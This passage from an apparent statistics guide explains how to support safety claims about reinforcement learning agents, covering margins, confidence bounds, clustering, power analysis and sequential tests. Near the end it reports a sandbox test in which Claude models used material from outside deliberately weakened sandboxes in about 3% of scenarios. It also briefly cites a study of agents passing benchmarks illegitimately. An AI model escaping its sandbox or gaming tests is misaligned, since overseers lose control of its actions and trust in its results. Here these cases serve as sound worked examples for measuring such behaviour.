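The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages investigators from setting or changing a margin after seeing the data, because they can rarely prove that the results didn't influence their choice. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which the 90% interval for a difference runs from −0.2 to 0.5 and researchers then choose a margin of 0.51 and declare the treatments equivalent. Researchers who always chose the margin this way would find equivalence in every study, whatever the true difference.

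Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin must be independent of the data, and that when it was set is only a guide to whether it is. In a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, the company had not set a non-inferiority margin, but the FDA's reviewer applied the usual one for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar). The upper bound was 0.3, so the reviewer accepted non-inferiority. Conversely, two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin of 2 percentage points that the investigators had set in advance. FDA advisers later judged that margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set the margin, since researchers have an incentive to choose one they can meet.

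A study can also change its margin by a rule fixed in advance. Quartagno and colleagues simulated trials that moved the margin along their curve if the reference rate differed from expectations. When they measured risk as a difference, the false-positive rate rose from the intended 2.5% to about 4% in some cases, which they could correct with a stricter significance level. An agent study could use the same approach when the reference turns out safer than expected, as long as the team publishes the rule first.

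Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should usually stop testing against a fixed margin and instead report the smallest margin the data support, which is the upper confidence bound. In the reference example, the team would report with 95% confidence that the new method's mean cost exceeds the reference's by less than 9.3. Readers could then compare 9.3 with the increase they would accept.

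A critic cited by Campbell and Gustafson warned that an identical second study would confirm such a claim only about half the time. This is correct if the claim is "the new method passes at 9.3", because the second study's bound would often be higher than 9.3. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is not a test result, and that its guarantee of lying above the true value in 95% of studies is more useful for decisions.

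The guarantee fails if researchers look at bounds for several confidence levels and then pick one they like. Koobs and Koning use e-values to allow this choice. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so in that case it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. For each possible margin Δ, they calculate an e-value against the hypothesis that the true difference is at least Δ. At error level α, they report the smallest Δ with an e-value of at least 1/α. Readers may choose α after seeing the e-values for all margins, and the actual error rate divided by the chosen α still averages at most 1.

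This solves the statistical problem, but someone must still decide whether an increase of up to 9.3 is acceptable. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed-margin test is appropriate when a decision depends only on whether the true value is above or below a threshold. A safety limit is such a threshold, so a team that claims to meet it should still test against a limit fixed in advance.

### Bio-creep

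Even a well-chosen margin can fail when a team uses it repeatedly. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, each may be slightly worse than its predecessor, a problem known as bio-creep. If each keeps half of its predecessor's effect, an eighth of the original effect remains after three generations.

Agents are more exposed to this than drugs are because developers update software often. Suppose a robot's original policy-training method has a true mean cost of 15 against a limit of 25. The team makes ten updates that each raise the mean cost by 2, and tests each new version against the previous one with a margin of 5.

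| Version | True mean cost | Increase over previous version | Increase over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Update 3 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| Update 5 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Update 6 | 27 | 2 | 12 |
| Update 10 | 35 | 2 | 20 |

If the team trains enough agents to bring the standard error of each difference down to 0.75, each update has a 99% chance of passing, and all ten pass about 91% of the time. These passes are not statistical errors, because every update is within 5 of its predecessor, and more data would make passing even more likely. But the sixth update exceeds the limit, and the tenth has more than twice the cost of the original.

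The simplest remedy is to keep comparing updates with the original version. The third update is 6 worse than the original, so it has less than a 5% chance of passing with a margin of 5. Testing every update against the fixed limit of 25 also stops the decline, but only after costs have risen most of the way to the limit. The FDA similarly protects against bio-creep by recommending a reference drug that has been compared with a placebo.

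A fixed reference doesn't remove the risk from repeated testing. If a team submits ten unsafe updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) compares simple approval policies for medical algorithms that developers keep updating after approval with two policies that limit errors over the whole series of updates. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies. The two stricter policies controlled the rate of bad approvals and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simple policies approved. Their guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same, so a robot team would need to retest the original version whenever the warehouse changes.

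## Which interval should be reported?

The test against a fixed limit compares an upper confidence bound with d, and a team can calculate that bound in several ways. The five runs in the example have a mean cost of 22.2, and the methods below give bounds from 29 to more than 1,000 for them. The right choice depends on how much data the team has and whether the claim is about the mean cost or the share of runs that break the limit.

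### The number after "±"

Papers often report a mean followed by "±" and a second number, which can stand for at least three different things. These entries all describe the same five runs.

| Entry | Number after the "±" |
|---|---|
| 22.2 ± 9.3 | Standard deviation of the run means |
| 22.2 ± 4.2 | Standard error |
| 22.2 ± 11.5 | Half-width of the two-sided 95% confidence interval |

Only the last entry is a 95% interval for the mean. The standard deviation describes how much the runs differ from each other, and it doesn't shrink as a team adds runs. With three runs, the half-width of the 95% interval is 2.5 standard deviations, but with 20 runs it is less than half of one. A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for this half-width will therefore overestimate the precision of a small study and underestimate that of a large one. The standard error is also a poor substitute. With five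 runs, the range within one standard error of the sample mean contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, even if the costs follow a normal distribution.

The ± notation is more confusing when costs are skewed. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained eight methods ten times each to steer a simulated vehicle within a lane. For the algorithm CPO, the total violation per episode, summed over time steps, was 1,005 ± 2,001 metres. They state clearly that the second number is a standard deviation, but anyone who read it as an interval would conclude that the violation might be −996 metres, which is impossible.

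Only the upper end of an interval matters for a safety limit, as in a non-inferiority test, so a one-sided bound fits the claim best. For the five runs, the one-sided 95% bound is 31, while the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 33.7. Papers should state which one they use, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs used this stricter 97.5% bound.

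### Bounds for the mean cost

The bound of 31 comes from the t formula given earlier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to decide whether to accept a language model. Its algorithm trains the model on one part of the data, then measures the cost of the model's responses to prompts from another part. If the upper bound on the mean cost is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

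Chittepu and colleagues point out that the t bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. This is a reasonable approximation with many responses, because the average of many independent values tends towards a normal distribution however the individual values are distributed. Five training runs are too few to rely on this.

The danger is greatest when a method fails rarely but badly. For example, a method might produce a policy with a cost close to 15 in 90% of runs and a cost of 150 in the other 10%. Its true mean cost is 28.5, which is above the limit of 25. But there is a 59% chance that five runs include no bad policy, in which case the team would see a small standard deviation and a t bound well below 25. The test would therefore pass this unsafe method 59% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

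#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed runs, doesn't assume a normal distribution. For the five runs, the 95th percentile of the resampled means is 29.2. This is lower than the t bound, so the bootstrap is less cautious here despite its weaker assumptions. One reason is that the resampled means have only √(4/5), or 89%, of the usual standard error. Unlike the t bound, the bootstrap also makes no allowance for s being a poor estimate of the true spread.

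The bootstrap does even worse if the bad run is missing, giving a bound of only 18.7 from the runs that scored 14, 18 and 19. Arawjo (2026) warns researchers against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 observations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. That cut-off would exclude almost every safe reinforcement learning benchmark if each training run counts as one observation.

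#### Bounds that assume no distribution

Some bounds hold for any distribution, as long as the observations are independent and lie in a known range. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the range is 0 to B = 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues give as an alternative to the t bound, leads to the upper bound

m + B × √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

where m is the average of n observations and α is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. The formula doesn't use the standard deviation, s, so it treats a method with nearly constant costs like one whose costs vary wildly. The empirical Bernstein bound does use it. A common version is

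m + s × √(2 ln(2/α)/n) + 7B ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The range B still appears in the last term, but that term shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so B matters much less in large samples. The table applies all four methods to the five runs and to a single policy that the team tested for 10,000 episodes.

| Method | Five runs (mean 22.2, standard deviation 9.3) | 10,000 episodes of one policy (mean 22, standard deviation 20) |
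|---|---|---|
| t | 31 | 22.3 |
| Bootstrap | 29.2 | about 22.3 |
| Hoeffding | about 570 | 34.2 |
| Empirical Bernstein | above 1,000 | 23.4 |

Both distribution-free bounds are too wide to be useful for the five runs. The team would need about 191,000 training runs to bring Hoeffding's bound down to 25 with the same mean. The bounds are this wide because they assume nothing about unseen runs, so they must allow for the possibility that the five runs missed a large share of bad policies. If 40% of a method's policies spent every step in a hazard, its mean cost would be at least 400, yet five runs would include none of these policies about 8% of the time.

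For the single policy, the empirical Bernstein bound is below 25, so the team could claim that this policy is within the limit without assuming anything about the shape of its cost distribution. Ten thousand episodes take 10 million steps, as many as one training run of a simple robot in Safety Gym. That much testing is reasonable when the policy will control a real machine.

For a claim about the method, the t bound is the most practical of the four when there are only a few runs. The team should state that the bound assumes roughly normal run means, and list the cost of every run so that readers can judge whether that is plausible. All four bounds also assume that the team fixed the number of observations in advance. A team that checks the bound after each run and stops when it passes needs an interval that remains valid under repeated checking.

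### Bounds for the share of unsafe runs

If the claim is about how often training produces an unsafe policy, the team classifies the policy from each run as safe or unsafe and estimates the proportion that are unsafe.

The Wald interval, the textbook interval for a proportion, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of runs that were unsafe, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. It fails when no run is unsafe, because p̂ and the interval's width are then both 0. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass tests illegitimately, rejects the Wald interval partly because it implies "certainty simply because no events were observed".

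The Wald interval is also too narrow in less extreme cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations of thousands of small language model evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, only 92.5% of the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while the Wilson interval performed well.

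The Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval contains every value of the true share of unsafe runs that a simple test would not reject. The standard error is calculated from the share being tested, not the observed share p̂, so the interval stays between 0 and 1 and has a sensible width when p̂ is 0. In the running example, one of the five runs is above the limit, and the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 62%.

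The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the share p at which the team would have only a 5% chance of seeing as few unsafe runs as it did. For one unsafe run in five, this means solving

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.66. The five runs therefore cannot rule out a method that produces an unsafe policy almost two times out of three.

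#### When no run is unsafe

The exact bound has a simple form when every run is safe. If a share p of runs is unsafe, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is large.

| Runs, all safe | Exact 95% upper bound on the unsafe share | One-sided Wilson bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 45% | 35% |
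| 10 | 26% | 21% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 50 | 6% | 5% |

A perfect record over three seeds is thus compatible with a method that fails more often than it succeeds.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally likely before any data are seen. If every run is safe, its upper bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for one more safe run, which gives 39% after five safe runs. Both intervals are good choices for describing a benchmark, where being right on average is enough.

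The exact bound is better for a safety claim because its error rate never exceeds 5%, whatever the true share of unsafe runs. If 36% of a method's runs are unsafe, a team still has an 11% chance of five safe runs in a row. The Wilson bound of 35% would then be too low, but the exact bound of 45% would still be correct.

#### Fifty seeds

Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) report Wilson intervals over 50 training seeds in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In one task, an agent controls three traffic lights in a row, and a particular sequence of signals permanently worsens congestion. They counted the seeds whose policies triggered this lasting increase in congestion in most test episodes. With their own method, no seed did so by the end of training, which gives an interval of 0% to 7.1%. With a standard deep learning agent that remembers four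 observations, 12 seeds (24%) did, for which the Wilson formula gives about 14% to 37%.

They also pooled all 2,500 test episodes for each method. Their own method triggered the harmful phase in 2.8% of episodes, although no seed did so in most of its episodes. The deep learning agent triggered it in 41.3% of episodes, well above the 24% of seeds that did so in most of their episodes. Both figures are correct, but one measures how often the harmful phase occurs and the other measures how many seeds usually trigger it. "Most episodes" would also be a lenient threshold for calling a seed unsafe in a safety claim, since a policy that caused congestion in 45% of episodes would count as safe.

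For the pooled episodes, Corazza and colleagues resampled whole seeds instead of using a Wilson interval, because the 50 episodes from one seed all test the same policy.

### Episodes from the same run

Episodes from one run are not independent evidence for a method claim, as explained earlier. Statisticians call groups of related observations like these clusters.

For k runs of m episodes each, the earlier formula for the variance of the overall average is σ_between²/k + σ_within²/(km). A correlation expresses the resemblance within runs, ρ = σ_between²/(σ_between² + σ_within²). It is 0 if all policies are equally safe and 1 if every episode of a policy has the same cost. Rewriting the variance in terms of ρ shows that clustering multiplies the variance of km independent episodes by

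1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

Even a small correlation matters when m is large. Ten runs of 1,000 episodes with ρ = 0.05 have a design effect of about 51, so the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 196 independent ones. Testing each policy for 100 episodes would give an effective sample size of about 168, and adding episodes per run could never raise it above k/ρ = 200. Doubling the number of runs would double it. With the values assumed earlier for the running example, ρ is about 0.17, and five runs of 100 episodes are equivalent to about 28 independent episodes.

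#### Ten runs of 1,000 episodes

Yun and colleagues used this design of ten runs and 1,000 episodes. In the lane task, the path the vehicle should follow leaves the safe lane by design, so the agent has to follow it less accurately to stay safe. An episode counts as safe only if the vehicle never breaks a constraint. For each method, they report the share of safe episodes, the interquartile mean of the ten policies' safety rates with a 95% interval, the worst policy's safety rate and the largest violation.

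| Method | Safe episodes | Interquartile mean of the ten safety rates | Worst policy's safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% (32.5% to 99.6%) | 0% |
| MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% (97.5% to 98.2%) | 96.8% |
| High-penalty SAC | 100% | 100% (100% to 100%) | 100% |

Treating CPO's 10,000 episodes as independent would give a Wilson interval of 63.3% to 65.1% for its 64.2% safety rate. The interval based on the ten policies is about 37 times as wide, although it describes the interquartile mean rather than the average. At least one policy failed in all of its episodes, while others were nearly always safe. The worst policy's safety rate shows this, but the interquartile mean partly hides it by discarding the extreme policies.

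MPS switches to a recovery policy when an action looks too risky. Unlike CPO's, its ten policies had failure rates that differed hardly more than they would by chance, so its ρ is close to 0 and its 10,000 episodes are almost as informative as independent ones. A team using CPO could lower its failure rate by testing each policy and discarding the bad ones, but a team using MPS would still have a failure rate of about 2% whichever policy it kept.

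High-penalty SAC, which subtracts a large penalty from the reward for each violation, has an interval of zero width because its ten results are identical and the interval is calculated only from their spread. The exact bound is more informative, since it shows that ten runs without an unsafe policy are consistent with up to 26% of runs being unsafe. This caution is justified, because in Yun and colleagues' second task, flying a quadrotor below a ceiling, the same method had some violations, and its worst policy was safe in 99.8% of episodes. Yun and colleagues' own method also has a zero-width interval on both tasks, but there is a mathematical argument for its safety that the interval doesn't reflect.

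#### How badly can an interval fail if it ignores clusters?

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) measures the effect of ignoring clustering in simulations of classifiers tested on clusters of related examples. One simulation used 50 clusters of 100 to 300 examples each, with a strong correlation of 0.8 within clusters. The true standard error of the classifier's sensitivity was 5.0 percentage points, but a formula that ignored the clusters gave 0.6, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 20% of the time. Increasing the number of clusters to 200 didn't help, because the formula still underestimated the standard error by the same factor.

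Hong and colleagues calculate the standard error from cluster totals instead, which raised coverage to about 94% in the same case. They advise more caution when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that a cluster correction based on the normal distribution was unreliable in small samples. When every run has the same number of test episodes, a team can average each run's episodes and then apply the t formula to the run means, which is how the bound of 31 was calculated.

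Results can cluster by prompt as well as by training run. One analysis in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by AI systems, has 750 runs per condition but only 50 different prompts. Resampling whole prompts gave appreciably wider intervals than the Wilson formula, and the audit uses the wider ones to decide which differences are real.

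*VoLo* (2026), which tests a system for multi-step robot manipulation, reports Wilson intervals from 42 real-robot trials per system, three on each of 14 tasks. The intervals are wide enough for a claim about those 14 tasks, but too narrow for a claim about new tasks if some tasks are much harder than others.

### A results table for the running example

A results table should show which claim each number supports. The five runs need two tables, one for claims about the policies and one for claims about the method. For both tables, we assume that the team tested each policy for 100 episodes and that the standard deviation between episodes was 20.

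| Run | Mean episode cost | One-sided 95% upper bound for this policy | Is this policy within the limit of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 17.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | 21.3 | Yes |
| 3 | 19 | 22.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 22 | 25.3 | Undecided |
| 5 | 38 | 41.3 | No (lower bound 34.7) |

| Claim about the method | Estimate from five runs | One-sided 95% upper bound | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost over runs | 22.2 | 31 | t, from the five run means |
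| Share of runs with a mean cost above 25 | 1 in 5 | 66% | Clopper–Pearson |

The team should also report each policy's reward and the cost of an unconstrained control. It should test the policy from run 4 for longer. If that policy is over the limit, two of the five runs are unsafe, and the upper bound on the unsafe share rises from 66% to 81%.

Given these tables, the warehouse owner could reasonably deploy the policy from run 1, 2 or 3. Since the team is choosing from five candidates, it should retest the chosen policy on new episodes before deployment, much as Chittepu and colleagues keep separate data for their safety test. The owner should not train a sixth policy with the same method and deploy it untested.

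## How many training runs and episodes does a safety claim need?

The five runs in the example have an average below the limit but an upper bound of 31, so the team must train more agents to claim that the method is safe. It can use power analysis to estimate how many it needs before training them.

### Power analysis step by step

The team first fixes the claim (here, that the method's true mean cost is below 25) and the permitted error rate (5%, one-sided). It then chooses the power, usually 80%, which accepts a one-in-five chance that a safe method will fail the test. It also needs a guess at the true mean cost, μ, because a very safe method is easier to certify than a barely safe one. Finally, it estimates σ, the standard deviation of mean cost between runs, usually from a small pilot study.

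The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. To pass, this average must be at least z_(1−α) standard errors below the limit, where z_(1−α) is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. An average that passes only half the time would be centred exactly on that threshold. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true mean has to be lower by another z_(1−β) standard errors, where β is the accepted chance of failure and z_(1−β) is 0.842. The gap between the limit and the true mean must therefore be

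d − μ = (z_(1−α) + z_(1−β)) × σ/√n,

and solving for n gives

n ≈ ((z_(1−α) + z_(1−β))σ/(d − μ))².

With the running example's σ of 9.28 and a true mean of 22.2, the formula gives 68 runs. The t-test needs one or two more because it estimates σ from the same runs. The table includes this correction.

| True mean cost | Gap below the limit of 25 | Training runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | about 530 |
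| 22.2 | 2.8 | 70 |
| 20 | 5 | 23 |
| 18 | 7 | 13 |
| 15 | 10 | 7 |

Halving the gap between the true mean and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If the true mean is 22.2, the method meets the limit, but the team's original five runs had only about a 14% chance of passing.

### Pilot studies and small samples

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer applied these steps to two versions of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on the simulated half-cheetah. One version explores by adding noise to its actions and the other by adding noise to its network's parameters. In a pilot with five seeds each, the second version earned 1,382 more reward on average, but the difference wasn't significant in a t-test. They calculated that a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten seeds would reduce this to 19%.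 When they used ten, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

Ten seeds were enough there because the difference was large, about 1.2 standard deviations. In the running example, the gap between 22.2 and 25 is only 0.3 standard deviations. So even if you have enough seeds to tell two algorithms apart, you may have far too few to show that one of them is within a limit.

Colas and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error. They ran the same code with two sets of five seeds, and the results differed significantly under both a t-test (p = 0.031) and a bootstrap test. To find out how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With groups of five, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The t-test's error rate was also slightly above 5%, possibly because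 the scores seemed to form two clusters instead of a bell curve. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs and suggest a stricter significance level for the t-test.

A small pilot can also make the main study too small. In one of their calculations, a study needs 17 seeds per algorithm, but a five-seed pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 40% would give an estimate of seven. They recommend 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main study than the formula prescribes.

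In the running example, the σ of 9.28 comes from five runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 5.6 to 26.7, even if the run means are normally distributed. If the true mean is 22.2, the team might need anywhere from about 25 to about 560 runs. Harder tasks and noisier evaluations can raise the number further, as the CRAX and Reveron-Fonseca results showed.

### Training to a stricter limit

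The formula requires the most training runs when an agent's true mean cost is just under the limit. Lagrangian agents tend to finish close to the limit, as they are trained to do. On the CRAX task, for example, five algorithms had mean costs between 24.8 and 25.2. With a true mean of 24.8 and the running example's σ, a team would need more than 13,000 training runs. The runs on that task varied much less, with a σ that may have been nearer 1.75, but the team would still need about 470.

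The remedy that needs the least compute is to train against a stricter limit than the one in the claim. If the team sets the training limit to 15 and the agents reach it, seven runs are enough to test against 25, whereas agents with a true mean of 22.2 need 70. In Safety Gym, that is 70 million simulated steps instead of 700 million. The agents usually earn less reward, because they take longer routes to stay further from the hazards. A team can try several training limits in a pilot and keep the one with the best trade-off, as long as it then tests that choice on new runs.

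Seven runs would be too few to test a method that occasionally fails badly. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 48% chance that none of the seven will. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A stricter training limit won't prevent these failures if they come from runs in which the constraint didn't work at all.

### Dividing a budget between runs and episodes

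For a claim about one finished policy, the sample size is the number of episodes. If the policy has a true mean cost of 22 and its episodes have a standard deviation of 20, the same formula gives about 275 episodes. At 1,000 steps each, these episodes use less than 3% as many steps as training one of Safety Gym's simpler robots.

A claim about the method needs both runs and episodes. Let σ_b again be the spread between policies and σ_w the spread between episodes of one policy, and suppose training one agent costs c_r and testing it for one episode costs c_e. For a fixed total budget, the overall average has the lowest variance when the number of episodes per run is

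E = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c_r/c_e).

In the running example, σ_w is 20 and σ_b is about 9. A training run of 10 million steps takes as many steps as 10,000 episodes, so the best choice is (20/9) × √10,000, or about 220 episodes per run. The table shows what can be achieved with a total of 100 million steps.

| Episodes per run | Training runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 |
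| 100 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| 220 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4.0 |

Any number of test episodes per run between 100 and 220 works about equally well. Using ten, about the number in some benchmarks, wastes part of the money spent on training. Using ten thousand wastes more, because testing then takes half the budget.

The best number of test episodes rises when training takes more steps relative to testing. If a training run takes 500 million steps, the best number is about 1,600 episodes, which together still take only 0.3% as many steps as the training.

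### Rare violations

To support a claim that violations are rare, the team has to plan around the number of violations instead of an average. The simplest plan is to run a fixed number of episodes and pass the policy only if none includes a violation. The upper bound given earlier for a record without violations determines how many episodes this takes at 95% confidence.

| Highest violation rate allowed | Episodes needed, all without a violation |
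|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same numbers apply to training runs if the claim is about how often a method produces an unsafe policy. If 59 runs all produce safe policies, this shows with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the method's runs are unsafe, but few benchmarks include close to 59 runs.

These are minimum numbers, and a study that uses them has low power unless the policy is much safer than claimed. A policy that violates the limit in 0.5% of episodes satisfies a 1% claim, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. To have an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.075%, or 13 times lower than the claim requires. A longer test that allows some violations can have more power. With about 1,940 episodes and up to 12 violations allowed, a policy with a 0.5% rate would pass about 82% of the time, and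 a policy with a 1% rate about 5% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries were about 70 times as common, so showing the same for injuries would take only about 3.9 million miles without one.

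Waymo announced in July 2025 that its taxis had driven 100 million miles without a human at the wheel. A commercial fleet can therefore reach the scale that looked impractical for test cars in 2016, but it does so by carrying passengers on public roads before the evidence about deaths is complete. Simulated agents are easier to test because an episode of 1,000 steps takes little computation. Even the 29,956 episodes needed for a 0.01% claim would take about 30 million steps, about as many as in three training runs of a simple robot.

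### Comparing two rates of about 3%

Comparing two small violation rates takes more data than many readers would expect. The AI company Anthropic tested whether its Claude models, working as agents, would stay inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that it had deliberately weakened. In November 2026, Faisal reported in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

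Suppose a company that uses Opus 5.5 will switch to Mythos 5.2 only if the switch raises this rate by less than one percentage point. That is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.01. For a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and 80% power, and assuming no real difference between the models, each model needs

(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967)/0.01² ≈ 4,900

independent scenarios. A test with 1,800 would have only about 40% power. With a margin of half a point, the requirement rises to about 19,500.

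Faisal gives the rates without intervals, but 1,800 independent scenarios would imply 95% Wilson intervals of about 2.4% to 4.0% for Mythos 5.2 and 2.6% to 4.2% for Opus 5.5. The observed difference of 0.2 points is about four scenarios. Its 95% interval runs from 1.35 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 0.95 points against it, so the switch to Mythos 5.2 narrowly passes. The result is fragile because the published rates have only one decimal place. If the unrounded difference were as small as 0.1 points, which is possible, the upper bound would be 1.05 points and the test would fail. Switching from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would fail even with the published rates, with an upper bound of 1.35 points.

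None of this affects the comparison with the older Claude Mythos 5, which used outside material in 39% of scenarios. A drop of 36 points would be obvious with 100 scenarios.

The figure of 4,900 falls if both models get the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones, because only scenarios on which the models differ add noise to the comparison. If one model fails half the scenarios that the other fails, about 2,500 are enough. The number needed rises if the scenarios are similar to one another. Faisal reports that Siren, a separate Anthropic test, has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, identical for every model, built on 26 sandbox environments. That is about 65 scenarios per environment. If results within an environment have a correlation of just 0.05, then for a claim about new environments the 1,700 scenarios provide only as much information as about 400 independent ones.

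### Several constraints at once

A real robot usually has more than one limit. It might have to avoid hazards, stay below a set speed, keep its battery charged, leave fragile objects alone and keep its distance from people. Suppose it meets all five and the team tests each with 80% power. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a study that looks well designed for each limit will probably fail a safe robot.

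For an 80% chance of passing all five tests, each test needs about 96% power. That takes roughly 80% more runs, or about 125 instead of 70 in the running example with a true mean of 22.2. In practice the tests are rarely independent, because the team measures all five costs on the same runs and one bad policy may break several limits together. A positive correlation raises the chance that a safe method passes all five, but with 70 runs that chance can't exceed the 80% chance of passing any single test. If four of the costs are far below their limits, those tests are almost certain to pass, and the team only needs to plan for the fifth.

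Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons, for example by dividing the error rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). A safety study needs this correction when a single pass is enough for a claim. If a team tests five unsafe methods at the 5% level and announces whichever ones pass, it has a 23% chance of calling at least one of them safe. Testing each at 1% reduces this to about 5%, but requires roughly 60% more runs for the same power. No correction is necessary if a method must pass every test before the team calls it safe, because a method that breaks one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

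### Stopping early

If a team checks its results as training runs finish and can stop whenever they look good enough, each check is another chance to pass by luck. For example, a team whose first five runs give an upper bound of 31 might keep adding runs and recalculating until the bound falls below 25. With an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, five evenly spaced checks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. With unlimited checks, a method exactly at the safety limit will eventually pass.

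Medical investigators solve this with group-sequential designs. They decide in advance when to look at the data, and they make each test stricter. One common design uses a significance level of about 1.6% at each of five looks. Another, by O'Brien and Fleming, is extremely strict at first and close to the usual level at the end. Allowing early stopping with this design makes the largest possible sample only about 3% bigger than that of a fixed study with 80% power.

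Some tests let a team check the results after every observation. This is simple for rare violations with the e-values described earlier, which measure evidence against a hypothesis. To test whether a policy's violation rate is below 1%, a team might start with an e-value of 1 and bet that the true rate is 0.1%. Each safe episode multiplies the e-value by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

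The e-value of a policy with no violations reaches 20 after 332 episodes, compared with 299 episodes for the fixed test. In exchange for the extra 33 episodes, the team can continue the study after a violation, which cancels the gain from about 255 safe episodes. But if the bet is poorly chosen, a policy that satisfies the claim may never pass. For example, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim, but its e-value tends to shrink against a bet of 0.1%.

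A confidence sequence does the same for intervals. It gives an interval at every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, is developing confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Off-policy evaluation is useful when nobody wants to try a new policy on patients before there is evidence for it. In a small grid-world game, the chance that an ordinary interval had missed the true value at some point kept growing as data arrived, while for the confidence sequence it stayed within the intended error rate. With a confidence sequence, a hospital could stop collecting data under its current policy as soon as there was enough evidence that another was better.

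The flexibility makes the intervals wider. A common type of 95% confidence sequence is at least about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval from the same data, so matching that interval's precision takes more than twice as many observations. Bongers also uses an asymptotic version, which is only approximately valid and needs large samples, so it suits thousands of episodes much better than a handful of training runs.

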